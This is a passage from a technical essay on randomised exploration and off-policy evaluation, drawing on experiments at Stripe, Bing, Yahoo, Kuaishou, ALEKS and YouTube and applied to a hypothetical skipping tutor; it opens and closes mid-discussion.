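| 6 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Standard deviation over repeated draws | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Uneven draws are common in a class this small. The tutor would serve three or fewer strong students in about one in seven classes, and ten or more in about one in fourteen. With many classes, all the columns approach 0.77.

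Dudík and colleagues compared the basic and doubly robust estimators on nine public data sets, in which the task is to sort cases into between four and 26 categories. Because they knew the right category for every case, they could hide the result of every choice except one picked at random, then check the estimates against the truth. Over 500 repetitions, both estimators were unbiased, and the doubly robust one had the smaller error. Estimates based on the model's predictions alone had a much larger bias. They did not test the self-normalized estimator, which in the class of 100 does slightly better than a doubly robust estimate with a poor prediction.

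### Where the estimates fail

If the propensity is zero, no weighting can recover the answer. The row of the table with no strong students served shows the result from each estimator in this case. The basic estimator counts all sixty missing students as failures, the self-normalized one leaves them out, and the doubly robust one uses the model's guess for them. Only the doubly robust estimate can be right, and the data can't show whether it is.

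An unlogged change has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Suppose an engineer lowers the exploration rate to 5% but the log still records 10%. The tutor now serves three strong students on average, and the analyst weights each by ten instead of twenty. The row for three students then shows roughly what to expect in every class, and more data would not help. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) reports such a problem at Yahoo, where unlogged business rules sometimes forced an article onto the front page. The rules changed the click rates of different algorithms by about the same factor, so comparisons between the algorithms still held.

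Very small propensities cause a different problem: they produce large weights, which can let a few items dominate the estimates. When Stripe first tracked its precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, both measures fluctuated sharply. Manapat traced the fluctuations to individual payments with scores near 100. If the system releases one in 10,000 such payments, each released payment has a weight of 10,000 and shifts the estimates when it enters the window and again when it leaves.

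Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, discard cases whose weights exceed a limit, which in practice they set at the fifth-largest weight in the data. This introduces a bias, but the bias is bounded if the outcome is. They therefore report two sources of uncertainty separately. One comes from having too few observations, and more of the same data will reduce it. The other comes from the kinds of case the system rarely tried, and reducing it requires changing how the system explores.

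The range of 0.20 to 0.80 for the class of 100 without exploration is uncertainty of the second kind, and adding another thousand such classes would not narrow it.

The estimators also assume that each case is separate from the others, which is often untrue:

- A fraudster whose payment fails may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat's solution is to make one random decision for the whole checkout session, and to release or block every attempt in it.
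- A Yahoo visitor who has seen an article several times may be less likely to click it. Ordinary visitors kept seeing the same leading article, while visitors in the random group usually saw a new one each time. To make the two groups comparable, Li and colleagues counted consecutive views of the same article as one visit.
- Advertisers may change their bids when a search engine changes how it places their ads, which affects the pages that other people see. Bottou and colleagues estimate the effect of a change "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", and recommend tracking other measures, such as human ratings of ad relevance, for signs that this assumption is failing.

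A student who gets an exercise served at random might explain it to a classmate who did not do it. The student's answer would still be good evidence of how hard the exercise is. But if the classmate learned from the explanation, comparing their later results would understate how much the exercise taught the student.

### Testing many policies on one log

A randomised log can also show how a policy that has never run would have performed. For each case, the weight becomes the probability that the new policy would take the logged action, divided by the probability that the old one took it:

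$$\hat V(\nu) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\nu(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_i}\,y_i$$

Here $x_i$ is what the system knew about the case, $a_i$ is the action it took, $\pi_i$ is now the logged probability of that action, and $\nu$ is the new policy. If the new policy would never have taken the logged action, the case gets a weight of zero. The new policy must not take any action that the old one had no chance of taking.

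Manapat's talk includes a miniature version with four payments that went through. A legitimate payment scored 10 and a fraudulent one scored 45, and each has a weight of 1. The system also released two payments that it would normally have blocked. One was legitimate, scored between 50 and 62, and has a weight of 4. The other was fraudulent, scored 65, and has a weight of 5. These four payments are enough to estimate the results of three different rules:

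| Block payments scoring above | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6/10 | 6/6 |
| 50 | 5/9 | 5/6 |
| 62 | 5/5 | 5/6 |

On these figures, a threshold of 62 would catch as much fraud as a threshold of 50 without blocking any legitimate payments. Four payments are too few to be conclusive, but the same arithmetic works on millions. To estimate the margin of error, Manapat suggests bootstrapping, which is drawing a new sample of rows from the log with replacement, redoing the calculation, and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times to see how much the results vary. Analysts can also use a log like this to test a policy invented a year later, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the policies that were running at the time.

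Li and colleagues tested the idea on Yahoo's front page, which highlighted one of about 20 news articles. For ten days in November 2009, one group of visitors saw articles chosen at random, which produced about 40 million records. To evaluate a new algorithm, Li and colleagues went through the records in order and had the algorithm choose an article for each one. If its choice matched the article the visitor had seen, they kept the record and let the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise they ignored the record.

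With $K$ articles and uniform random choice, a record is kept with probability $1/K$, so each evaluation uses about one record in 20. The kept records have the same distribution as records from running the algorithm live. Li and colleagues checked this against another group of visitors, who saw the articles that Yahoo's own system rated best. The click rates estimated from the random records were very close to the real ones, both for individual articles and for whole days.

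The method is less dependable for algorithms that learn as they go, because early luck can determine all their later choices. Li and colleagues construct an extreme case with two articles, one that everybody clicks and one that nobody does. An algorithm picks one of them permanently based on a feature of its first visitor, with an equal chance of picking either. Its expected click rate is 50%, but any single run through the log gives 0% or 100%, however long the log is. Averaging several runs solves this. The real algorithms they tried were much steadier, and their estimated click rates varied by less than 2.5% between runs on random halves of a day's data.

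Choosing every item at random would be unacceptable in most settings. In a test that probably inspired Stripe's approach, Bottou and colleagues used gentler randomisation on Microsoft's Bing search engine. Bing places an ad above the search results only if the ad's score exceeds a minimum. For each page in the experiment, the system multiplied this minimum by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The team collected 22 million pages in five weeks.

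Reweighting those pages gave estimates of how many ads and clicks, and how much revenue, Bing would have had with a higher or lower minimum. A second group of pages ran with the minimum about 18% lower, and its results closely matched the estimates. Randomisation slightly increased the number of ads above the search results and made no significant difference to clicks or revenue.

The company could use the same pages to answer questions nobody had asked when the experiment began, such as what would happen if the minimum depended on the search query. It could also use them to work out how much randomisation it could tolerate next time. But the estimates were much less certain for settings outside the range the random multiplier had covered.

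Researchers could use a properly weighted log from E-gostky to estimate the rate of false skips under any other threshold, because every exercise has some chance of reaching the student when its turn comes. But since the override works in only one direction, they could not use the log to estimate how much students would learn if the tutor skipped more. Randomising the threshold itself, as Bing did, provides evidence about both raising and lowering it.

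### Random videos in a feed

Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users, tried random insertion on a large scale in spring 2022. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting data set. Each time the app prepared a list of videos for one of the chosen users, there was a fixed chance that it would replace one video, picked at random, with another drawn with equal probability from a pool of 7,583. Users did not know which videos were random. Over about two weeks, the app recorded 12 kinds of response, including clicks, likes and viewing time.

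The published data contain 1,186,059 random exposures to 27,285 users, an average of 43 each. Some earlier data sets contain more random exposures, including one of Yahoo news clicks with almost 46 million, but they don't identify which user saw which item, and they cover at most a few hundred items. Others are small and record ratings instead of everyday behaviour. In one, also from Yahoo, 5,400 people each rated ten randomly chosen items. Such ratings show what people think of an item when asked, but not whether they would stop scrolling to watch it.

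Researchers can use the random exposures as a separate test set without weights, because every video in the pool had the same chance of appearing. They can then test a model trained on ordinary recommendations on videos that no recommender picked for the user. This avoids the problem Chaney and colleagues warned of, in which tests on one recommender's data favour similar recommenders.

Combining the random and ordinary exposures is harder. Gao and colleagues keep the insertion probability secret to protect the company's commercial interests, so outsiders can't calculate how likely any particular exposure was. The pool is also tiny compared with the 32 million videos in the full data, so nearly all of them had no chance of being inserted at random.

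The data set has some selection bias of its own. Gao and colleagues began with over 200,000 users and removed everyone with fewer than ten random exposures. People who use the app more see more random videos, so the remaining users probably use it more than average. Anyone who left the app early in the experiment, perhaps because of poor recommendations, would be missing.

### Random mastery thresholds

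ALEKS, a tutoring system with over 7 million users, randomises how much practice students must do. Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues report the results in *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*. A student works on one topic at a time until her score reaches a threshold. A correct answer earns one point, or two if it directly follows another correct answer, and a wrong answer can lower the score by one. The low threshold is three points, which takes at least two correct answers, and the high threshold is five, which takes at least three.

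Normally, ALEKS uses an initial test to assign the low threshold to topics the student may already know and the high threshold to topics she probably doesn't. The ordinary records are therefore misleading, because they seem to show that extra practice makes students forget. Several weeks after mastering a topic, students answered almost 70% of questions correctly if the topic had the low threshold, but only about 55% if it had the high one.

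Since April 2023, whenever a student starts a topic, ALEKS has assigned the high threshold at random 5% of the time and the low threshold at random another 5%. In the remaining 90% of cases it follows its usual rule. Matayoshi and colleagues compare only the two random groups, which are comparable without weighting because every topic had the same chance of entering either one. They could have used weighting to include the other 90%, but a topic that normally has the high threshold gets the low one only 5% of the time, and these rare cases would still limit the precision.

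By November 2024, the two groups contained almost 33 million attempts to learn a topic:

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Topics mastered | 78.9% | 80.9% |
| Average time per topic | 6.6 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Average actions on mastered topics | 7.4 | 5.4 |

Matayoshi and colleagues needed a second random choice to measure forgetting, because a model selects most of the questions on ALEKS's regular progress tests, partly based on how the student did while learning. Each test also includes one extra question that covers a randomly chosen topic and doesn't affect the student's result. These extra questions provided 1.4 million observations. Students remembered topics slightly better after the high threshold, by nearly three percentage points in the first week and mostly by less than two later.

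Under random assignment, the difference was in the opposite direction from the one in the ordinary records. This result broadly agreed with an earlier analysis by the same team, which had compared only topics close to the cutoff between the two thresholds. The earlier analysis had largely corrected for the selection bias without an experiment, but it could not show whether the result held for topics further from the cutoff.

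Even the randomised comparison involves some selection. The memory questions cover only mastered topics, and slightly fewer students reach the high threshold, so those who do are probably a little stronger. Matayoshi and colleagues acknowledge this but don't try to separate it from the effect of practice. A rough calculation suggests that it could matter. About 2.5% of those who mastered a topic under the low threshold would have fallen short of the high one. If all of them later forgot the topic, that would explain about 1.5 points of an average difference of about two. The real share is probably smaller, since they are unlikely to have all forgotten.

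The high threshold also helped more when a student's first answer on a topic was wrong. Among these students, 58% remembered the topic after the high threshold and 55% after the low one, compared with 68% and 67% of those whose first answer was correct. A tutor could use that difference to decide which students can skip the extra practice.

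## How often and where to explore

E-gostky overrides 10% of its skips, and Stripe at first let through 5% of the payments it would have blocked. The best rate for a system depends on how many cases the policy withholds, how precise the estimates need to be and how much is lost on each explored case.

### What a given rate buys

Suppose that the policy withholds $n$ exercises and serves each of them anyway with probability $\varepsilon$. It collects about $n\varepsilon$ answers. If the students would succeed with probability $p$, the standard error of the estimated success rate, meaning its typical distance from the truth, is about

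$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n\varepsilon}}$$

The cost grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but the error shrinks only with its square root, so halving the error takes four times as much exploration. The table assumes 1,000 skips, a success rate of 0.9 and two minutes per exercise:

| Exploration rate | Expected answers | Standard error | Student time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.095 | 20 |
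| 2% | 20 | 0.067 | 40 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.042 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.030 | 200 |
| 20% | 200 | 0.021 | 400 |

If the exploration rate is low, the school may also miss the problem entirely. With ten explored students, there is a 35% chance that all of them succeed. The school would then see no false skips, although about 100 of its 1,000 skips were false. With fifty explored students, the chance that all of them succeed is about 0.5%.

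Getting a standard error of 0.03 takes 100 answers, however many skips there are. A school with 200 skips would have to explore half of them, while a platform with a million could explore one in 10,000.

Precision is also worth more to the platform, because each estimate affects more people. Let $c$ be the cost of one explored exercise, and suppose that each skip costs $v$ for every unit of squared error in the estimate. The total cost is

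$$cn\varepsilon + vn\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n\varepsilon}$$

which is lowest at

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{v\,p(1-p)}{c\,n}}$$

With 100 times as many skips, the best exploration rate is a tenth as high, and the platform explores ten times as many exercises in total.

However, $n$ includes only the skips relevant to one estimate. A million skips spread over the 702 exercises in E-gostky's course would be about 1,425 per exercise, so a standard error of 0.03 for every exercise would require an exploration rate of 7%. In E-gostky's much smaller trial, roughly 128 of the 213 students in the analysis used the engine in the first half of the course. If it would have skipped an exercise for half of them, 10% exploration produced about six answers and a standard error of 0.12. This is too imprecise to correct the average for one exercise, but answers pooled across the course could give a usable estimate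 of the overall false-skip rate.

Rare outcomes require even more data. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) ran simulations on data from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, with click rates between 0.12% and 0.78%. It left out runs with 10,000 visitors because the algorithm could not learn reliably from so few. Splitting those visitors evenly among eight items would give each item about two to ten clicks. Having more options also requires more exploration. In these simulations, the exploration rate, set partly by a privacy rule, rose from 10% with two items to 30% with eight.

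On a large platform, a low exploration rate can be enough. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) compared two starting rates for new thumbnails. At 3%, a new thumbnail became the winner 71.65% of the time, compared with 71.73% at the higher rate. The argument for the higher rate was that developers could hardly see a 3% share of traffic on their dashboards and thought the platform was neglecting their work.

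### Interrupted skips

The rate per exercise understates how often students notice exploration. If the system decides at random, separately for each exercise, whether to explore, a 10% rate interrupts about 41% of skips that span five exercises. A 5% rate interrupts about 23% of them, and a 1% rate about 5%.

The school can get the same number of answers with fewer interruptions by drawing once for the whole run. The student does all five exercises with a probability of 10% and otherwise skips them all. Each exercise still has a propensity of 0.1, but 90% of runs are uninterrupted. The engine would have to store the draw, since it reevaluates the upcoming exercises after each one.

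The drawback is that a few students get five needless exercises in a row. Their answers also provide less information about the overall false-skip rate, because one student's results tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.25, five answers from one student provide about as much information as 2.5 answers from different students. The average for any single exercise is just as precise, since each student answers it once either way.

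### Where to spend a fixed budget

A flat rate explores obvious skips as often as doubtful ones. Suppose 400 of 1,000 skips are near the threshold and 18% of those are false, while the other 600 are well above it and 3% of those are false. The school can explore 50 of the skipped exercises.

| Placement | Explored near the threshold | Explored well above it | False skips caught | Standard error of the overall false-skip rate |
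|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rate of 5% | 20 | 30 | 4.5 | 0.039 |
| More near the threshold | 30 | 20 | 6.0 | 0.036 |
| Only near the threshold | 50 | 0 | 9.0 | No estimate without assumptions |

The middle row gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate. It follows a standard survey sampling rule that divides the budget in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. The gain in precision is small, but the school catches a third more false skips with the same budget. Exploring only near the threshold catches twice as many as the flat rate and gives the best evidence on whether to move the threshold a little, but it leaves the other 600 skips unchecked. Stripe's falling propensity is a similar compromise to the middle row.

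Another approach explores where the estimates are uncertain. *Upper confidence bound* methods add a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated payoff and choose the option with the highest total. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Online Matching*, describe a system for YouTube based on one such method, LinUCB, which scores an item $a$ for a user with features $x$ as

$$x^\top\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}$$

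The first term is the predicted payoff. The second is large when few similar users have seen the item, because the matrix $A_a$ accumulates the features of everyone who has. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose one video has a 10% click rate after 10,000 views, and a second has 8% after 100. Adding one standard error to each gives 10.3% and 10.7%, so the system shows the second video. If that video's click rate is still 8% after 400 views, its score drops to 9.4% and the system goes back to the first.

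A tutor withholds exercises when its estimate of success is high, so it has to subtract the exploration bonus from that estimate. It would skip an exercise only if predicted success stayed above the threshold after subtracting, say, one standard error.

That rule is deterministic, so two students with identical records on the same day always get the same decision. Every propensity is then 0 or 1, which rules out weighting. *Thompson sampling* avoids this by drawing a random value from the system's range of plausible values and acting as if it were true. A tutor would draw a success rate and skip the exercise only if the draw exceeded 0.80. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (2026) shows that, under this kind of sampling, every choice allowed by a system's constraints has a probability above zero.

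That probability can become tiny, however. Take the sixty strong students whose average success rate is 0.86, because ten of them have a hidden misunderstanding. The table shows what each method does as answers from similar students accumulate:

| Earlier answers | Estimate minus one standard error | Decision with the bonus subtracted | Chance of serving under Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
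| 10 | 0.75 | Serve | 29% |
| 60 | 0.82 | Skip | 9% |
| 600 | 0.85 | Skip | About 1 in 90,000 |

Both methods stop exploring because the group's average success rate is now well known, even though 14% of the skips are still false. The methods measure uncertainty about that average, and more answers reduce this uncertainty without identifying the ten students. A school that wants to keep monitoring false skips therefore also needs a minimum exploration rate.

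Confident starting estimates can reduce exploration. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) compared a comment recommender that began with no preferences against two versions that took their starting estimates from a language model. The versions with language model estimates showed fewer distinct comments and gave more of the views to a small set. This is efficient if the estimates are good, but it leaves less data for finding out when they are wrong.

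A *reserved slot* fixes the amount of exploration in advance. Yi and colleagues give 1% of daily traffic, chosen at random, as a typical amount. Their system also narrows what it explores: it groups users by taste and links each group only to videos that a separate model scores as promising for that group. Some narrowing is unavoidable with millions of new videos a day, but the system cannot show a user videos that aren't linked to her groups.

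A tutor could reserve one place per lesson for a random exercise it had skipped. Every student would then spend the same amount of time on exploration, but the propensities would differ. A student with twenty skipped exercises would have a 5% chance of getting each one, and a student with four would have a 25% chance, so their answers to the random exercises would need weights of 20 and 4.

### Rates that decline

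If nothing changed, exploration would become less valuable over time. The hundredth answer to an exercise adds much less than the tenth, but each takes a student the same two minutes. So it makes sense to lower the rate of exploration as answers accumulate, but not too fast. If a school explores 100 skips in the first week and $100/t$ in week $t$, the total grows slowly but without limit. With $100/t^2$, the total never passes 165, so some uncertainty is never resolved.

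Schools change as new classes arrive, teachers alter their lessons and publishers revise exercises. Suppose the tutor makes 1,000 skips a week and explores 10% of them in the first week, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and so on. Over a 40-week school year it collects about 428 answers. If a new edition of the course arrives after week 30, only 28 of the answers come from the new edition, and the 400 earlier ones outnumber them by 14 to 1. Exploring at a constant rate of about 1.1% would have produced the same total, but with 107 answers from the new edition, which would have cut the standard error from 0.056 to 0.029.

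When the success rate keeps changing, old answers go out of date, so the error can't shrink indefinitely. If answers stay useful for $W$ weeks and the tutor makes $n$ skips a week, the best achievable standard error is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/(n\varepsilon W)}$. If the exploration rate falls to zero, the school eventually has no current answers. A sensible schedule would start with a high rate for each new exercise, lower it to a fixed minimum and raise it again after a known change.

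### Exploring within a limit

A lender that explores by approving applicants below its cutoff takes a small risk on those just below it, but may lose the whole loan on those far below. *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) therefore limits how far below the cutoff the lender explores. The lender approves everyone who scores above the cutoff $\theta$, approves those between a lower bound and $\theta$ with probability $\varepsilon$, and rejects everyone below the bound.

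They set the bound using the estimated distribution $\hat F$ of unqualified applicants' scores. The lender picks a reference point $\hat\omega$ in that distribution, such as its median, and places the bound so that the same share of unqualified applicants falls between the bound and $\hat\omega$ as between $\hat\omega$ and the threshold:

$$\hat F(\text{bound}) = 2\hat F(\hat\omega) - \hat F(\theta)$$

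If the threshold is at the 90th percentile of unqualified applicants and the reference point is at the 50th, the bound is at the 10th. Moving the reference point to the 60th percentile raises the bound to the 30th and makes exploration shallower.

The lender can also use the reference point to check its estimate. If the estimate is right, half of the unqualified borrowers between the bound and the threshold will score above the reference point. If more than half do, the lender raises its estimate. Borrowers above the threshold were certain to get a loan, so the method keeps only a random share $\varepsilon$ of them in the update. This serves the same purpose as weighting but discards data, as does the filter for crime reports that Ensign and colleagues designed.

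Yang and colleagues prove that a lender that never explores eventually overestimates the scores of both qualified and unqualified applicants. With bounded exploration, the estimates converge to the true values if each score distribution has a single peak and only one unknown parameter, and the exploration rate stays above zero. They motivate the work with the upward trend in American credit scores, but their proof relies on the true distributions staying fixed while the lender learns.

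In a simulation, the true reference points were 10 for qualified applicants and 7 for unqualified ones, and the lender's initial estimates were 11 and 8. Without exploration, the estimates stayed too high. Bounded and unbounded exploration both corrected them, but unbounded exploration was faster. It also produced the fewest wrong decisions, followed by the deeper and then the shallower version of bounded exploration. When the researchers weighted mistakes exponentially by their distance from the threshold, this order reversed. A bound is therefore worthwhile only if mistakes far from the threshold do much more harm than those near it.

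The researchers also varied the depth of exploration directly, by placing the reference point at the 50th, 55th or 60th percentile. Deeper exploration approved more unqualified people at first, but it corrected the estimates faster and eventually rejected fewer qualified people.

They then tested the method on three real data sets, including 48,842 American census records, where they used an income above $50,000 as a proxy for being qualified. The method started from a biased estimate based on 2.5% of the records and corrected most of the errors as the rest arrived, but the small-$n$ problem recurred for qualified non-White people, who had only 1,080 records. The estimate for this group reached the true value only after the researchers added synthetic records from the same group. The method also requires combining each person's features into a single score, which reduced performance by about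 5%.

Nobody observes outcomes below the bound, so the proof assumes the shape of the distribution there, much as item response theory filled in the strong students' answers. If many applicants below the bound would repay, as in the constructed example from Valdrighi and colleagues, the lender won't find out. In the tutoring example, exploring only near the threshold would miss the 18 of the 90 false skips that lie beyond the limit. If the rate beyond the limit were 15% instead of 3%, it would miss 90 false skips there, and the explored answers would be the same.

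A tutor also has less need for such a limit. Students far above the threshold finish an exercise fastest, so exploring with them takes less time than exploring near the threshold.

Another idea in the same paper may suit schools better. The lender can offer some applicants a small loan instead of a full one. This costs less if they default, but it is less informative because some people who would default on a large loan repay a small one. In simulations where half of the unqualified applicants repaid the small loan, the estimates improved more slowly but total losses were lower. Similarly, a tutor could ask one question from a skipped exercise. Some students who don't understand the topic would still answer correctly, so the results would understate the rate of false skips.

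### The case against deliberate exploration

Random overrides burden some people to improve decisions about others, and Slivkins and colleagues add that these overrides complicate the software. Some theoretical results suggest that random overrides are unnecessary if users are varied enough.

*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies a greedy policy, which gives each person whichever of two options has the higher estimated payoff. The expected payoff of option $i$ for a person with features $X$ is $X^\top\beta_i$, and the policy estimates each $\beta_i$ from the people who received that option. The policy's *regret* is the payoff it loses compared with always choosing the better option for each person. Under the paper's conditions, regret after $T$ people grows in proportion to $\log T$, the slowest rate any policy can achieve.

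The main condition is *covariate diversity*. For every vector $u$, the smallest eigenvalue of

$$E\left[XX^\top\,\mathbf{1}\{X^\top u\ge 0\}\right]$$

must exceed some positive constant. In other words, if any flat boundary through the origin divides the population in two, the people on each side must still vary in every direction. A greedy policy draws such a boundary when it compares its two estimates. The condition guarantees that both options keep going to a steady share of people, and that those people differ enough to correct the estimates.

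Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, reach a similar conclusion while assuming less variety. They let an adversary choose everyone's features, then add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each one. If one formula applies to all the options, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{Td}/\sigma^2$, where $d$ is the number of features, so the average loss per person tends to zero. If each option has its own formula, the policy first needs some observations of every option, or it can keep choosing badly forever. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that, with enough diversity, the greedy policy's regret grows at almost the best rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem.

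Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison on 524 public data sets in which the greedy policy beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400. But Slivkins and colleagues describe the evidence from large experiments as mixed, and say it confirms the need to explore in some settings.

Ordinary training methods can also add randomness. *RIE-Greedy* (Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues, 2026) studies models that add decision trees one at a time and stop when another tree no longer improves predictions on a random held-out part of the data. With two options, if training stops before the first split, the model rates them equally and the policy picks one at random. This is more likely when the evidence for a difference is weak. If one option has succeeded 60 times in 100 and the other 50 times in 100, the policy picks the second about 8% of the time, close to the rate under Thompson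 sampling.

They tested this in simulations built from about 200,000 decisions about which promotional offer to email a customer. With many customer features, a greedy policy did about as well as policies that explored. With only two features, a greedy policy without early stopping did badly. When customers' preferences changed over two weeks, the early-stopped model adapted fastest, and extra exploration helped little or not at all.

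However, every run began with 1,000 offers chosen at random, so every run included some exploration. The model also retrained only once per batch of 100 customers, so similar customers in a batch would usually get the same offer. An analyst would have to refit the model many times on each batch's data to recover the propensities.

A skipping tutor meets few of the conditions behind these results:

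| Condition | Does the tutor meet it? |
|---|---|
| Each choice reveals its payoff | Only when it serves the exercise |
| Payoffs follow a linear or similarly simple formula in the recorded features | Not for students with a hidden misunderstanding |
| People on both sides of any boundary vary in every direction | No, because the rule uses a fixed threshold |
| People keep arriving from the same population | Not reliably, since students learn and classes change |
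| Some initial observations of every option | Yes for the original course, no for new exercises |

In the third row, the fixed threshold acts as a constant term in the payoff formula, and Bastani and colleagues point out that a constant term violates covariate diversity. The estimates can then rank one option below the other for everybody, so the greedy policy never tries that option again and can't correct the estimates if they are wrong. For a tutor, this would happen if every student in the class appeared able to skip an exercise.

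E-gostky does well on the last row because 714 students had completed the whole course before it launched. If success follows a simple curve, those records and the weaker students' continuing answers might be enough to make good decisions about most students. The theorems are only about good decisions, though. A school may also want to know its false-skip rate, and a greedy tutor could make few mistakes without producing any data to prove it.

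Bastani and colleagues also propose a compromise called Greedy-First. It starts with the greedy policy and tracks how much the people who received each option vary in the direction where they vary least. If this variation grows too slowly, the algorithm switches to deliberate exploration. A tutor could run a similar check for each exercise and turn on overrides when strong students had almost stopped answering it. But the check uses only recorded features, so it would not flag an exercise that many strong students still answered but the ten with the misunderstanding always skipped.

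## What exploration has returned, and who pays for it

Exploration can help overlooked content find an audience, give the next model better training data, and show which of several decisions works best so that the system can adopt it. An experiment that measures one of these benefits may miss the others. The strongest evidence from live systems comes from video recommendation and tutoring.

### Splitting the videos as well as the users

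Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, tested exploration on a Google short-video platform with billions of users. Such platforms usually test a change by dividing users at random into two groups, giving one group the new version and comparing how much each group watches. With exploration, this comparison captures the downside but little of the benefit. Only the exploring group is shown unproven videos, but if one of them turns out to be good, the system soon recommends it to the other group too, because both groups share a catalogue.

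A small test also collects little data on each video. If 5% of users explore the whole catalogue, each video gets about a twentieth of the exploratory views it would get if everyone took part, so few videos get enough views to show whether people like them.

Su and colleagues therefore split the videos too. For example, 5% of users might see only one 5% slice of the catalogue, while another 5% of users see only a different slice. Each video then gets as much exploration as it would in a full launch, and a discovery in one group can't help the other. For the same reason, the team often kept all of a creator's videos in one slice.

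One group used the ordinary recommender. The other used the same recommender but reserved some places for videos that were new or had few positive interactions. The system picked these by their similarity to what the user had watched before, so the exploration was not random. Once a video had collected a set number of positive interactions, it got no more help, and the team counted only the interactions that came afterward. The exploring group had many more successful videos by this measure:

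| Positive interactions after the help ended | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The similar increases in the last three rows suggest that exploration found future hits as well as videos with modest audiences. The gap in the one-week figures also widened during the experiment, which the team traced to creators in the exploring group making more videos that became popular.

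These figures measure the number of successful videos, not how much people watched. An increase of about half at every level implies that the successful videos together received about 50% more interactions. Su and colleagues report no such growth in overall activity, so much of the additional audience presumably came from other videos, perhaps older ones. That is good for the new creators, but it doesn't show that viewers were better off.

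### Do viewers benefit?

To connect catalogue size to viewers' satisfaction, the team ran a second experiment that hid a random share of the catalogue from each user in the test groups for four weeks. The hidden videos stayed the same for each user but differed between users, so no video disappeared from the platform. The system also gathered extra candidates to replace the hidden ones, so that its ranking stage still had as many videos to choose from.

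Su and colleagues estimated how many users had a satisfying interaction each day, using a model based on satisfaction surveys. This number fell when the system hid videos, and the loss grew over the four weeks. The loss also increased roughly linearly with the number of videos hidden. They conclude that exploration improves long-term satisfaction by enlarging the set of videos that can find an audience.

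The conclusion is plausible, but it combines two experiments that changed different things. The second hid videos at random, including established favourites, whereas exploration promotes videos that don't yet have an audience. Losing a favourite may matter more than gaining a new video. The team also warns that the benefit could level off once the catalogue is large enough.

Yi and colleagues, whose YouTube system explores with an uncertainty bonus, measured the short-term loss in user engagement from exploring. In one test, they split both users and videos, and explored a pool of roughly ten million recent videos. More videos passed each threshold for daily views, and engagement fell by only 0.05%. The increase in views is weaker evidence than the increase in later positive interactions, because a system can give any video more views by showing it more.

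In another test, a small part of the traffic explored and the rest received the best discoveries:

| Traffic used for exploration | Engagement in that traffic | Engagement in the rest | Engagement with new videos in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.16% | +0.08% | +5.25% |
| 2%, with three times as many videos | −0.19% | +0.15% | +8.33% |

Adjusted for the amount of traffic, the gain was about 50 times the loss in the first row and 39 times in the second. A longer comparison, over several weeks, found 0.04% more daily active users.

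Some of the loss from exploration is avoidable, because it depends on how quickly the system updates. When Yi and colleagues delayed updates by 20 minutes, the total reward from explored videos fell by 12%. A 40-minute delay lowered it by 23%, because the system kept showing poor videos after viewers had rejected them.

Exploration can even raise engagement from the start. Su and colleagues tried a form of Thompson sampling when ranking videos. In an ordinary six-week test on 0.3% of traffic per group, the number of satisfied daily users rose, and users responded positively to 1.25% more topics. The number of videos that found an audience within a week grew by 5% to 6%, far less than with reserved places. A platform that compared the two methods only by the number of successful videos would therefore choose reserved places, which have less direct evidence of benefit to viewers.

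### Better data for the next model

Neither of these tests isolates the effect of better training data, the benefit that matters most for a tutor with biased averages. In an ordinary test, both versions usually learn from the same pool of records. Exploration also typically takes up only 1% to 5% of traffic, too little to change that pool much.

In an appendix, Su and colleagues describe an experiment that avoids this problem. One group of users got the ordinary system, and another got a system that explored by Thompson sampling. The team trained a separate model on each group's data, then gave the models to two new groups of users, with exploration switched off for both. Any difference between the new groups had to come from the training data.

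To measure uncertainty, the team trained five versions of the last part of each model and checked how much their predictions differed. The versions trained on exploration data agreed more closely. That alone is weak evidence, because five versions can share a mistake. But users who received recommendations from that model were also more satisfied, and the difference grew over three months. The team graphs this gain but doesn't state its size. The gain is good evidence that exploration data helps a later model, although the experiment measured satisfaction, not selection bias itself.

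In tutoring, the evidence on training data comes from simulated students. In *AdaTutor*, Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi (2026) trained a language-model tutor to choose among six teaching strategies, such as a hint or a worked example. To collect training data, they had a program write one response for each strategy at every turn of a dialogue. A second language model played the student and attempted the problem ten times after each response. If one response led to more correct answers than any other, it became a training example.

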